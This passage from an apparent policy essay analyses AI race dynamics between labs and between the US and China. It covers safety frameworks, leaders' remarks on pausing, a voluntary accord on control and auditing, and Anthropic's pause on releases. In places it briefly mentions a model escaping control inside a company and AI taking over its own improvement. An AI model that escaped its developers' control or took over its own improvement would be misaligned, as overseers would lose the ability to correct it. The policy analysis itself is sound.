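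Two other companies have said they might accept weaker safeguards depending on what their competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 warned that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Such clauses make the ratchet in the basic model possible, because one company's carelessness can give another a reason to take less care.

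### What company leaders said in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* as evidence that each firm would rather slow down, but only if its rivals did the same.

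If the two men meant what they said, their companies resemble the states in the pause-or-race model that pause when their rival pauses and race when it races. But a developer that intended to race whatever happened could have given the same answer, since it would gain even more than the others if they all paused. The men gave up nothing by answering this way, so their answers are weak evidence of which kind of developer each company is.

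In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established firms and their profits.

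That criticism also affects how much the leaders' support counts as evidence. A limit that slows every company equally leaves the leading one in front, so that company can favour the limit without being willing to slow down alone. It may support the limit because it fears a disaster, because it wants to protect its position, or both.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a halt or pause in AI development as both infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits will be great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, he wrote, it would stop. He still wants development to go more slowly through what he calls the most treacherous stretch. He proposed that American law should require:

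- assessments of risk
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like that of employees
- speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely
- a slower pace at the frontier of AI

Amodei therefore believes strongly in the prize and wants to slow down. This is consistent with the formula for enmity (e) if he also thinks a disaster would be terrible.

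But Amodei also has a reason to stay ahead that doesn't depend on how interested any particular rival is. He argues that a leading company can do more to spread good safety practices, because those practices attract recruits and customers, and other firms then copy them. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that holds this view might give up part of a large lead, as Amodei says Anthropic has done several times, but it would be reluctant to give up all of it.

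### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes the four layers of control that the accord asks of each company:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
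- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though according to its text it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. It doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so each signatory can comply in full and still race.

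Audits could lower the danger without slowing anyone, by making companies do more or better safety work. In the three-laboratory scenario with a 75% chance of disaster, Gan estimates that requiring every laboratory to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, would lower the chance to 54%. The laboratories would undo part of the benefit by racing faster, since greater safety makes speed less dangerous. With the same share of computing power used for safety and a common rule on research, the chance would be about 4%.

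The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Meetings between competitors can raise antitrust concerns, especially if they lead to an agreement on the pace of development. Gan distinguishes common standards for safety or pace from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. A signatory that slowed down might therefore be unable to prove it to the others, who would then have less reason to slow down in return.

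### What has slowed so far

Anthropic took a more concrete step on the day of Amodei's November essay. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic says it wants to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

Holding back a new model is better evidence of restraint than a statement in an interview, because the company gives up sales. But the company can still train stronger models and use them internally. Pausing releases keeps a new model away from people who might misuse it, though it does less to reduce the risk that a model escapes control inside the company.

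This kind of pause can even make it harder for rivals to slow down together. Rivals can see the models a company has released, but often not the ones it uses internally, so a longer wait before release gives the company more time to build a hidden lead like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If Anthropic slowed its research as well as its releases, it would need some way to show rivals that it had.

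We also can't infer from the pause how Anthropic would respond if a rival lost interest. The company said it paused for safety, and a developer that comes to see more danger in its own work should slow down whatever its rivals believe about the prize.

### How far Washington and Beijing believe in the prize

American officials often talk about AI as a contest with a single winner. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

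The government's actions fit this belief less well. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that was sure the first advanced AI would settle the balance of power would presumably not sell its main rival the means to build it. Officials may instead hope to keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, or may have given in to industry pressure. Whatever the reason, the sales suggest that fear of losing the race does not determine every decision.

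The evidence about China points towards doubt, but it is more limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the claim that China is racing for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that favour speed.

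Some evidence points the other way. In October 2025, NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also notes that some actors outside the United States want to develop AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks. Interest among researchers or companies is not the same as belief among national leaders, but a government can quickly adopt its companies' ambitions.

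Public silence is also hard to interpret. Chinese leaders might say little because they doubt the prize, because they lack the chips to compete for it, or because they don't want to alarm the United States. Only the first reason would give them a low e. A government that badly wanted the prize but lacked chips would be a convinced laggard, the more dangerous position in Stafford and colleagues' model.

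The available evidence doesn't support a simple contrast between an American government that believes in a large prize for winning and a Chinese government that doubts it. It is better evidence of what officials say than of how much they privately think coming first matters. A government may also invest heavily in AI for economic growth without believing that coming second would be a disaster.

### Whether American leaders have used Chinese doubt as a reason to slow

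In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out four assumptions behind the case for an American race: AGI is feasible soon, it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, national security depends on who controls it, and another country is racing or soon will be. They argue that without the last assumption, the United States has no urgent need to race.

American companies and officials have mostly made that assumption. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has cited competition with China in arguing against some rules on the use of copyrighted material. In August 2026, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The Trump administration has cited the risk of falling behind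 as a reason to oppose regulation. In these arguments, none of them treats Chinese doubt as an opportunity to take more care.

A race is attractive on this view even against a rival that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the view with the following payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 3 for each | 0 for the United States, 4 for China |
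| The United States races | 4 for the United States, 0 for China | 2 for each |

If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If China holds back, the United States still does better by racing, with 4 instead of 3. Someone who accepts these payoffs would therefore not slow down on learning that China had lost interest, and would conclude only that the prize was easier to win.

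Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the payoffs because racing also endangers the country that wins. Suppose the added danger lowers a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5 without changing the other payoffs. The United States would then hold back if it expected China to do so, and race if it expected China to race, so evidence of Chinese doubt would matter a great deal. People who agree that China isn't racing can therefore still disagree about whether the United States should slow down, because they disagree about how much danger a lone racer would create for itself.

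Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument closest to the idea that a leader can slow down without losing the race. In June 2024, he argued that the United States should compete fiercely because a "healthy lead" would let it give up some of that lead to work on safety. His argument relies on American superiority, so he wants the country to speed up before it slows down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the American government might not choose to use its lead this way, and that China might attack before the lead became decisive.

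Amodei wants the United States to pursue cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Export controls hold China back, which gives the United States room to slow down whether or not Chinese leaders care about the prize. The controls might also lead those leaders to conclude that the United States is trying to keep a decisive technology for itself, and so to care more about the prize.

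A country without any rival might still hurry to develop AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two reasons that supporters of racing give. The first is that advanced AI could cure diseases and make people richer, and delay would postpone these benefits. The second is that researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to control them, in which case slower development would also slow safety research. This second reason conflicts with the assumption behind Gan's 69-month pace that safety research keeps advancing during the extra time.

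### Whether visible restraint could reassure a rival

A leader that slows down might also change what its rival wants. A rival that expects the winner to dominate it has a strong reason to take risks, and evidence that the winner would leave it alone should weaken that reason.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They worry mainly that a frightened rival might start a war to stop American development, but they add that fear could also push rivals to develop AI recklessly themselves. They propose restraint in how a country uses AI, which it could in principle practise without slowing down.

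In the basic model, such a promise raises L, the value of losing, for the laggard. Suppose the laggard values a win at 10, a disaster at −10 and its rival's win (L) at −6, so its e is 16/20, or 0.8. If it comes to believe the winner would leave it alone and share some of the benefits, L might rise to 2 and its e would fall to 0.4. When both sides can see that the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.25 to 0.5 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 50%, even though the laggard values winning as much as before.

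The difficulty is making the promise believable. A government can make a broken promise costly, for example by making it in public so that other countries and its own voters will hold it to account. It can also try to make domination harder, perhaps by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI systems. Patell and Guest identify several problems:

- **The change in power.** An aggressive country could behave well until it had overwhelming power and then break its word. The penalty would have to outweigh the gain from domination, which could be enormous.
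- **The change in leaders.** The people who make a promise may lose office or change their minds, so a rival can believe them and still fear their successors.
- **Weak penalties.** American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit.

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be hard to demonstrate if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain decisive power. A modest signal might be enough if rivals doubted that such power was possible or that the United States would want to use it against them. Rivals without those doubts would need much stronger guarantees.

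They also answer two objections. One is that companies build AI, while their proposal is aimed mostly at the government. They reply that the government can buy AI from the companies, and that rivals may not distinguish between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success at Go as a sign of American state power. If rivals see things this way, one American company that races could undo the effect of all the others' restraint.

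The other objection is that reassurance is a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would benefit from a lower risk of war, and that it sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability rather than victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives a precedent for sharing safety technology. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its weapons.

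Slowing down could have the opposite effect from a promise not to dominate. A rival that stayed out because it expected to lose might see a slower leader as a chance to win. A distrustful rival might think the slowdown was a trick, as the Soviet biologists did when Nixon renounced biological weapons. The slowdown would reassure such a rival only if the rival could check that development had slowed.

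### What would tell the two answers apart

Several observations would help to distinguish a leader that eases off from a convinced side that presses on.

| What to look at | A leader easing off | A convinced side pressing on | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power spent on more capable models | Falls after a rival drops back | Stays the same or rises | Rarely |
| Time between building a model and releasing it | Grows while work on stronger models slows | May grow while work on stronger models continues | Release dates are, but the rest often isn't |
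| Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead | The company delays and cites its lead | The company has a clear lead but finds reasons not to delay | Partly |
| Government policy after news that a rival isn't racing | More time for testing and less pressure for speed | The same deadlines and spending | Laws and most budgets are, but secret programmes aren't |

In each row, a slowdown is evidence that a rival's weak interest makes a race safer only if it comes after the leader learns of that interest. The evidence is stronger if nothing else changed at the same time, because a chip shortage, a new law or a frightening test result could slow a company down even if its rivals were as keen as ever.

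Outsiders can't see most of the information needed for this comparison. Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks but may remove sensitive details. It must share the complete reports with at least 200 employees, and outside reviewers can see everything except what the law or the company's legal rights require it to cut. Embedded evaluators might see more, including how much effort goes into new models while releases are on hold. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. If evaluators could publish monthly changes in a company's research effort, its rivals would know whether it had slowed down, and researchers could compare the timing with what those rivals were doing.
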